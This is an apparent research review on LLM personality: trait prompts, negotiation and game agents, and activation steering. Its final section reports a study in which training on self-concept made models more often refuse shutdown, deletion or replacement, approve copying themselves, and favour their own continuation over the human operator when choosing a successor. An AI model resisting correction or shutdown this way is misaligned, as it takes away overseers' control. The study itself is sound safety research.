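Han and colleagues used the same 12 models to test what happens when a developer adds a trait to the prompt, which correlations between self-reports and default behaviour can't show. They replaced the usual system prompt with a persona such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", using three phrasings of the instruction and three sets of adjectives for each. A second persona was high in self-regulation, with adjectives such as "disciplined" and "goal-oriented".

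The models then filled in the questionnaires again. They answered the moral dilemmas with the agreeable persona and played the card game with the self-regulation persona.

Finally, the researchers checked how well they could tell from a model's scores whether its prompt had contained the persona. They used logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta z$$

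Here $P$ is the probability that the persona was in the prompt, and $z$ is the score, measured in standard deviations from the average. Each one-standard-deviation rise in the score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by $e^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0, the score doesn't help predict whether the persona was present. The ranges below cover the three phrasings, and the last column converts the published coefficients into odds.

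| Persona | Score | Coefficient $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeable | self-reported Agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | yielding on moral dilemmas | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulation | self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulation | cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The self-reports made the personas easy to detect, but the choices hardly helped. The highest coefficient for yielding, 0.32, was significant, but none of the coefficients for the card game were.

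The coefficients measure how reliably a score separates the two kinds of prompt, not how far the score moved. An aligned model gives nearly the same questionnaire answers every time, so a rise in its Agreeableness score from only 4.3 to 4.7 could be enough to identify the persona almost without error.

The self-regulation persona also changed answers about other traits. Self-reported Conscientiousness was a better indicator of the persona than self-reported self-regulation was, with coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8. Agreeableness and Openness fell, although both had risen together with self-regulation in the aligned models' default answers. The persona seems to have produced a stereotype of a disciplined person who is somewhat cold and narrow-minded.

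When Kocielnik and colleagues prompted models with personas in their later experiment, the models' self-reports became more consistent between conversations, but their behaviour still did not match their self-reports. Some of the same researchers found the same mismatch when they steered models' activations instead of prompting them.

### Would an agreeable speaker give in?

The persona experiment is evidence against trait prompts only if the trait should have changed the choice, which is doubtful for the moral dilemmas. They have no objectively correct answer, and the user states the opposite opinion and calls it more ethical without giving an argument. The persona's adjectives include "compassionate" and "empathetic", which could just as well make a character stand firm to protect whoever would be harmed.

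An agreeable person who disagrees would probably do so gently, acknowledging the other view before explaining their own. The models could not do this because they had to answer with a single word. The expectation that agreeable people yield is also based partly on studies of how job applicants try to impress interviewers, which is a very different situation. A developer might be glad that a friendly assistant keeps its moral judgement when a user objects.

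The card game has a similar problem because the goal in its prompt, to maximize points, has a calculable answer. Suppose that 29 cards each earn 10 points and three each lose 25. After 21 good cards, the eight remaining good ones would add 80 points in total and the three bad ones would subtract 75, so another card is worth turning. After 22, the totals are 70 and 75, so the player should stop. A disciplined player and an impulsive one would both stop at 22 if they did this calculation. The label "goal-oriented" could also encourage a model to take more risk if it had been too cautious before.

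Both personas also specified qualities that were already in the aligned models' self-descriptions, and Han and colleagues did not test a disagreeable or impulsive persona.

Analysing all 12 models together may also have hidden some effects. In the analysis of default behaviour, small models that rated themselves as more agreeable yielded less, while large ones yielded more. If the agreeable persona also had opposite effects in small and large models, those effects would partly cancel in the combined coefficient.

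Larger models looked somewhat more coherent. Associations between self-reports and behaviour ran in the same direction as in humans 82% of the time for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance, and with 12 models, the probability of at least one such result by luck is about one in four. In the later experiment, Qwen's task-specific answers correlated with behaviour at .72, one of the best results, but its Big Five answers correlated at only about .08. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's task-specific correlation was −.53, so size alone does not produce coherence.

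Han and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model might follow the persona more closely by first working out what an agreeable person would do, or it might calculate the best number of cards and ignore the persona. Contreras included some reasoning models but did not use trait prompts. Sakai and colleagues used trait prompts with GPT-5 but set its reasoning to the minimum. It is still unclear how reasoning changes the effect of a trait prompt.

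### Bargaining agents

Negotiation gives an agreeable or stubborn agent more chances to act on its trait. In *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, Huang and Hadfi (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents bargain over 60 products from online listings. Each agent received an ideal price, which it kept from the other agent, and a random Big Five profile written as 15 adjectives, some preceded by "very" or "a bit". A third model extracted the offers from each of the 1,499 dialogues.

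To measure how well a seller did, they calculated

$$u(p) = \frac{p - p_{\text{low}}}{p_{\text{ideal}} - p_{\text{low}}}$$

where $p$ is the final price, $p_{\text{ideal}}$ the asking price, and $p_{\text{low}}$ the lowest price at which the sale would be worthwhile. If a lamp is listed at 100 dollars and is worth selling for at least 60, a sale at 70 scores 0.25. The buyer's score works the other way round. The table gives the correlations between each trait and these results.

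| Trait | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's concessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | −.26 | −.06 | .26 |
| Conscientiousness | .13 | .04 | −.10 |
| Neuroticism | .06 | .04 | −.07 |
| Extraversion | −.03 | .04 | .04 |
| Openness | .00 | .00 | .02 |

Agreeable sellers conceded more, earned less and had shorter negotiations. They also made slightly more deals, on terms fairer to both sides. These correlations are about as large as psychologists usually find between a trait and a specific behaviour in people, though Huang and Hadfi call them mild. The products, the other agent and the remaining four traits also varied at random, so no single trait could explain much of the outcome.

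As in FATE-5's dialogue test, the random profiles make it unlikely that another trait caused the effect attributed to Agreeableness. The adjectives are a bigger concern because the list for Agreeableness includes "generous" at one end and "stingy" at the other, and describing an agent as stingy is almost an instruction about the price.

Other simulations also found that Agreeableness affected negotiations:

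- In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, a 2026 paper on refund negotiations, agents with high Agreeableness had given up more than 40% of their original demand by the final turns, while those with low Agreeableness stayed below 10% for most of the dialogue.
- In *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), simulated job candidates negotiated with an AI hiring manager. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal 95% of the time, and disagreeable ones never did.
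- *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports that Agreeableness improved most ratings of simulated low-stakes negotiations but moderately reduced the points earned.

Trait prompts can affect a model's choices more than the same traits affect people's. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compares simulated buyer-seller disputes with disputes between people. Higher Agreeableness lowered GPT-4's scores in both roles, but no trait was significantly related to the human participants' scores. This is a problem for anyone using such agents to predict how people would negotiate.

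### Refusing the deal

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) compared high and low Agreeableness with a baseline that had no trait prompt. Many of the dialogue experiments lacked such a baseline. The buyer and seller agents could make an offer, accept one or walk away. Both agents received the same trait, and the prompt for low Agreeableness used seven adjectives, such as "very unkind" and "very selfish". The table gives the percentage of 100 negotiations that ended in a deal.

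| Model | No trait prompt | High Agreeableness | Low Agreeableness | Low, in milder words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

The paper also gives Claude's baseline as 40%, but the difference is large with either figure. High Agreeableness clearly raised the number of deals for GPT-4o and Claude, so both models had room to become more accommodating in this task, whatever their answers to a questionnaire would be.

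GPT-4o agents with low Agreeableness almost never accepted an offer, but they still bargained, moving away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% by default. When the researchers instead told GPT-4o agents to keep making proposals and never accept, the agents moved away from their opening offer in only 63% of negotiations.

The low-level prompt also contained "very uncooperative", which is close to an order not to agree. Keluskar and colleagues therefore tried a milder description of someone direct, independent-minded and "skeptical of consensus". The effect shrank but did not disappear. This suggests that insulting adjectives exaggerate the effect of a trait, though scepticism about consensus is also a reason to turn down a deal.

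The same adjectives affected programming results much less. In teams of three agents that wrote small games together, disagreement rose from 2% to 51% of what Claude agents said to one another, but the number of project milestones they completed barely changed, from 12.1 to 12.4. GPT-4o's teams also became hostile, but the fall in their milestones, from 10.9 to 9.5, was not significant. Grok-3's milestones fell significantly, from 14.4 to 10.9. The experiment used only five programming tasks, so it could have missed moderate effects in the other models.

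Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code limits the damage because it has to follow strict rules however rudely the agents discuss it. When teams developed research ideas in ordinary language instead, GPT-4o's milestones fell from 10.5 to 3.5. Claude's stayed about the same, so the kind of task does not fully explain the result.

### A cooperation game without conversation

Sakai and colleagues found an even more extreme effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where the agents never talk. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more points in any single round, but a player who does it repeatedly may lose the other's cooperation.

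GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each played 100 ten-round games against each of five programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The fourth, tit-for-tat, began by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move. The fifth cooperated until the model defected, then defected for the rest of the game.

Each model's prompt included its own questionnaire scores as a personality profile. The researchers changed one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others as they were. With Agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with the programs. With Agreeableness at 5, both cooperated more, and GPT-4o lost points to the programs that exploited it. GPT-5 was more selective and cooperated less with those programs. The other four traits had little effect, though Extraversion had a small effect on GPT-3.5-turbo.

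Low Agreeableness even overrode the instruction to collect as many points as possible. Cooperating for all ten rounds against tit-for-tat earns 30 points, while always defecting earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine).

The prompt makes this result less surprising. It describes an agent with an Agreeableness score of 1 as "strongly prioritizing self-interest" and one with a score of 5 as "highly cooperative", in a game where one of the two moves is called "Cooperate". It also instructs the model to consider its traits when making decisions. The experiment is strong evidence that models act on such a description, but weak evidence that they infer on their own what a disagreeable character would do.

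*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) describes a larger simulation in which Gemini 2.0 Flash agents moved around and chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The correlation between their assigned Agreeableness and how often they cooperated was .55, about twice the strongest correlations in Huang and Hadfi's negotiations.

### Why a trait might affect choices made through talk

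In a negotiation, an agent's words can influence its later choices, because they become part of the text from which it predicts its next tokens. A seller agent that has just written "I completely understand, money is tight for everyone" is more likely to lower the price in its next sentence. If $T$ is the trait prompt, $x$ the situation, $w$ the words that the agent writes before it decides, and $a$ the choice, then

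$$P(a \mid T, x) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid T, x)\, P(a \mid w, T, x)$$

The trait can affect the choice directly (the second factor) or by changing the words that lead up to it (the first factor). When the model has to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, no words come before the choice, so the trait can only affect it directly. In a long negotiation, the effect can also build up, because the other agent responds to the sympathetic remark, and both the remark and the response become part of the next prompt.

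Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment supports part of this explanation, since models' stated intentions were related to yielding only when those statements were still in the conversation. But the explanation can't account for every result. A trait changed every choice in the prisoner's dilemma without any talk, and Claude's results in the programming teams stayed the same despite a great deal of hostile talk.

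The match between the trait words and the available choices explains more of the differences. "Stingy" implies how to respond to a price, and "cooperative" almost names a move in the game. "Compassionate" does not indicate whether to change one's answer to a moral dilemma, and "disciplined" does not indicate how many cards to turn over. This would also explain why Agreeableness dominates the bargaining and game results, since it is the trait whose vocabulary is about giving way to others.

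If so, these experiments are weaker support for trait labels than their large effects suggest. A developer who wants a hard bargainer can ask for one directly. A trait label would be more useful if the model could infer from it how to act in situations the label does not mention.

Researchers could test this by giving agents only the label "low Agreeableness" and calling the two moves in the game "A" and "B". They could also let models with an agreeable or disagreeable persona write a few sentences to the user before answering the moral dilemma. If yielding then changed with the persona, the one-word format would be a likely reason Han and colleagues found so little effect.

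## Trait directions inside the model

Persona prompts are poorly suited to comparing a model's self-description with its choices. Han and colleagues used words such as "disciplined", which are much closer to the statements in a questionnaire than to a number of cards. This similarity in wording alone could explain why the self-reports changed and the choices in the card game did not. In a steering experiment published in October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model's activations instead of its prompt. They applied the same change during the questionnaire and the gambling task.

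### Building and adding a direction

For one of their directions, the researchers wrote five pairs of descriptions, each contrasting a thrill-seeking person with a cautious one. In one pair, the first person is "easily bored by routine" and the second is content with it. They ran the model on each description together with a neutral snippet of text and recorded its activations at the last token. In each layer, they subtracted the average for the cautious descriptions from the average for the thrill-seeking ones.

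The difference can be a hundred times larger in one layer than in another, so the researchers first shrink or stretch it to a length of 1, written $\hat{v}$. They then measure $\sigma$, the amount by which the model's activations normally vary along that direction. While the model answers, they change the activations $h$ at every token in a band of middle layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat{v}$$

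Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for thrill-seekers and (1, 1) for cautious people. The difference is (2, 0), so $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0). If the first number normally varies by 0.5, $\alpha = 1$ raises it by 0.5 and does not change the second. The researchers ran each test once with $+\alpha$ and once with $-\alpha$, and measured the effect as the difference between the two results.

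The model has no trait word to repeat, and the two tests run in separate conversations. If the direction represented a general willingness to take risks, both results should change. The researchers recalculated $\sigma$ for each test, so the intervention is the same relative to the model's normal variation, but not in absolute size.

### Nine directions for risk-taking

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. In the card game, the researchers did not have the model write an answer. They read the probability it gave to every possible number of cards $k$, from 0 to 32, and calculated

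$$\log \frac{P(k > 16)}{P(k \le 16)}$$

which rises as the model leans towards turning over more than half the cards. They scored the balloon task in the same way, using the number of pumps.

The self-report measures were a 44-item Big Five questionnaire with no mention of risk and a survey of how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things. The Big Five answers were combined into a single risk score, because people who take more risks tend to be higher in Openness and Extraversion and lower in the other three traits.

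The researchers built trait directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups. They also steered each model with eight random directions to measure how much an arbitrary direction changes the results. The table gives median effects in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. An effect counted only if it changed the results in the intended way and exceeded about 3.5 standard deviations.

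| Source of the direction | Methods | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Five descriptions of a risk-taker | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Descriptions of a person who likes risk | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the task | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk survey) |

The descriptions passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report results and in none of the 40 results for choices (five kinds of description, four models and two tests of each type). Stronger steering did not help, as the average effect of the descriptions on choices stayed between 0 and 1.3 at up to eight times the main strength.

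To find the directions based on the model's own choices, the researchers sorted versions of the game by how many cards the model was inclined to turn over, then subtracted the average activations for the low half from those for the high half. These directions passed in all 16 results for choices and hardly moved self-report. But they don't seem to represent a taste for risk either, because a direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. They probably encode something closer to "give a higher number in this game."

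Only the task instructions moved both, passing in 11 of 16 results for choices and 24 of 32 for self-report. One of these instructions was "Flip as many cards as possible", which mentions a large quantity as well as risk. To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for surface cues such as quantities, task wording and answer format. They then removed from the steering direction $v$ whatever it shared with each cue direction $q$:

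$$v \leftarrow v - (v \cdot q)\,q$$

After this removal, the instructions kept 32% of their effect on choices, too little to pass the threshold at any strength, while the own-choice directions kept 74%. The cues are arguably part of the instruction, since taking more risk in this game means turning over more cards. Even so, no direction moved both kinds of answer through a shared attitude to risk.

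The two kinds of direction were also close to perpendicular, so the researchers could combine them freely. They mixed an own-choice direction $B$ with a self-report direction $S$, using a weight $\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and rescaled the result:

$$v = \text{normalise}\big[(1-\beta)\,B + s\,\beta\,S\big]$$

Reported and enacted risk moved in the same direction in 91% of cases with $s = 1$, but in opposite directions in 77% of cases with $s = -1$ (at least 69% for every model). A model could therefore give more cautious questionnaire answers while leaning towards more cards, so a developer can't use the questionnaire to check the model's behaviour.

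Steering with trait descriptions is weak compared with prompting, which might explain why choices did not change. To test this, the researchers put the same texts in the system prompt, where they typically had about eleven times the effect. The prompted descriptions moved gambling choices in the intended direction in all twelve combinations of text and model, but typically by less than a fifth as much as they moved self-report. This ratio is rough because log-odds from a questionnaire and a card game are not strictly comparable.

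### From gambling to conversation

The experiment is strong evidence that, in these four models, describing oneself as a risk-taker and choosing a risky number depend on largely separate directions. It is weaker evidence that the models lack a human kind of coherence because, as Kocielnik and colleagues note, people's scores on gambling tasks also correlate only weakly with risk questionnaires and with one another.

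The experiment also barely tests conversational attitude. No model wrote a reply, and the Big Five directions combined all five traits into one risk profile, so the results can't show how an Agreeableness direction would affect a chat. Warmth and talkativeness are properties of the text itself, so a direction could change them without having to affect a separate decision.

Evidence on steered conversation is mixed. In the FATE-5 experiment, people recognised the traits of steered agents fairly well, though the dialogue sounded unnatural. Frising and Balcells (2025) saw little change in conversation in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted each trait score. The Extraversion direction did affect the model's answers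 when it had to pick five statements about itself from a list of ten. With stronger steering, the model replaced "I have little to say" with "I make friends easily".

When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the direction had no visible effect on these choices. It also changed little in open-ended replies, such as those to an unhappy customer. Frising and Balcells judged those replies by inspection, without raters, and they added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, which may be too brief an intervention to affect a long answer. Their result is a reason to test steering in the setting where it will be used, but it doesn't prove that steering can't change a conversation.

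A broader audit suggests that the effect of steering depends on the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b towards 53 traits and used gpt-oss-20b to score the replies. Sarcasm, impoliteness and exaggeration were easy to amplify in both models, but some personality directions that worked well in Qwen3-8B had little effect in gpt-oss-20b. Steering vectors can thus often change tone, but none of these experiments tested whether that change also alters what an agent does later in the conversation. Bargaining would be a good test because a researcher could steer a seller towards high Agreeableness without putting "generous" in its prompt, and see whether the price falls.

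### Why replies return to the default manner

In long conversations, personas tend to fade into the model's default manner. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that manner in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and calculated the dimensions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main dimension ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants.

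The default assistant sat only 3% of the full range from one end of this dimension, but much nearer the middle on the next nine. When the researchers repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" were at the assistant's end, and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" were at the other. Using a label for low Conscientiousness or high Neuroticism therefore means asking the model to leave its usual region.

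When prompted to play a role close to the assistant persona, such as a lawyer or an economist, the models usually took on the job but kept their identity as an AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named the company that had developed it. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The conversation also affects the model's position on the axis. In simulated chats without a persona prompt, the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position. Technical questions and practical requests kept the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular voice moved it away. Luz de Araujo and colleagues similarly found that characters faded faster when users wanted ordinary help.

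Alignment training does not seem to delete a model's other manners, such as rudeness. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, built directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during the training of OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. These early directions could still steer the finished assistant, though fine-tuning on sample answers weakened the effect of impoliteness, and preference training weakened the effects of evil and sycophancy. A label or a steering vector can therefore still make the model rude, but training has made it more likely to be polite when the conversation gives no strong reason to be otherwise.

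The default also limits how much a label for a desirable trait can add. Zeng and colleagues found that all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, including "collaborative" and "goal-oriented", were already strong in both models. Steering raised them by an average of only 2 to 4 points out of 100, compared with 11 to 21 points for general traits such as humour and anger. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because a trait that starts at 90 can rise by at most 10. The researchers only tried to strengthen traits, so the small gains don't show whether the defaults are hard to weaken.

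### Training a model on what it is

Self-description can still matter when training builds it into the weights. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained models only on answers about what "I" refers to, then looked for changes in their decisions. They used five open models: gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. They trained five versions of each model, one each to identify with its weights, the running process, the model family, its goal and its preferences.

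Each version was trained on 1,200 questions and answers. The version that identified with its weights learned, for example, that it ends when those exact numbers no longer exist anywhere. Another model checked that no answer expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement, so the data contained no claim that ending would be bad.

In the first test, a maintainer proposed ending or replacing one of the five things, and the model could approve or decline. The table gives average rejection rates, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

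| "I" refers to | Proposed change | Original models | Version trained on this identity | The other four trained versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | replace them and delete all copies | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | end it | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | delete the rest of the series | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | replace it | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | replace them | 97% | 91% | 67% |

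Compared with the original models, rejection rose by 18, 32 and 43 percentage points for the first three identities and did not rise for the last two. But in their main text, Hao and Ho report gains of 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 points over the original models. Those figures are much closer to the gaps between each trained version and the others, so they overstate most of the changes from the original models.

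The original gpt-oss also distorts the averages, because it refused to decide in most of these cases. Excluding it raises the rejection of a new goal from 64% to 79%, while rejection of new preferences stays at 98%, already near the maximum. The evidence is therefore good for three identities, suggestive for goals and uninformative for preferences.

Training made the models resist some changes more and others less. Versions that identified with the model family rejected replacement of their weights only 5% of the time, far less often than the original models. Versions that identified with the running process also became more protective of the model family and the goal. When the models had to rank what to carry over to a new system, the version that identified with its weights put its exact weights first in 90% of answers, compared with 5% for the original models.

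Hao and Ho then asked about copies, because the same weights or goal can exist in several places at once but a running process cannot.

| Identity | Calls an identical copy itself | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an unneeded copy of itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None trained | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
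| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The answers about replacement followed the definitions closely. A version that identified with its weights usually refused to have them deleted, but accepted it when an identical copy would survive. The results for self-copying were less uniform. Gemma's approval fell from 69% before training to between 3% and 12% across its trained versions. In the other four models, approval rose from at most 3% to between 12% and 97% for the identities that can exist in several places. Some of that rise was a general tolerance of copying, because approval for copying an unrelated model also rose, from 0% to between 13% and 29%.

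The training also changed the models' decisions about a successor. The original models chose to have the successor follow the human operator in 96% of answers. Versions that identified with the family, goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46% of answers, and chose about equally often to train the successor as their own continuation. When asked to choose the successor's training data, the five kinds of version favoured their own definition of identity in 67% to 88% of answers.

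Hao and Ho conclude that the models want to continue themselves, but a general preference for continuity explains much of the result in one of their tests, without any special concern for the self. Versions that identified with the family, goal or preferences passed these on to the successor at least 94% of the time, but the original models also passed on their preferences in 98% of answers. When the successor belonged to an unrelated system, the trained versions of gpt-oss and Gemma chose almost identically. The rate fell clearly only in Muse, by 13 to 28 points.

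The gambling choices did not change but these decisions did, probably in part because the definitions relate directly to these decisions, as "stingy" does to a price. Hao and Ho also trained the models' weights and used larger models, so the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

In Hao and Ho's study, the models made every decision by answering a hypothetical question with a short explanation, and their answers had no consequences. These answers are closer to questionnaire responses than to choices in the card game, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that answers of this kind can change while choices in a task stay the same. A stronger test would give the trained versions control of a simulated server, schedule the deletion of their weights as part of a routine job, and record whether they carry out the deletion.
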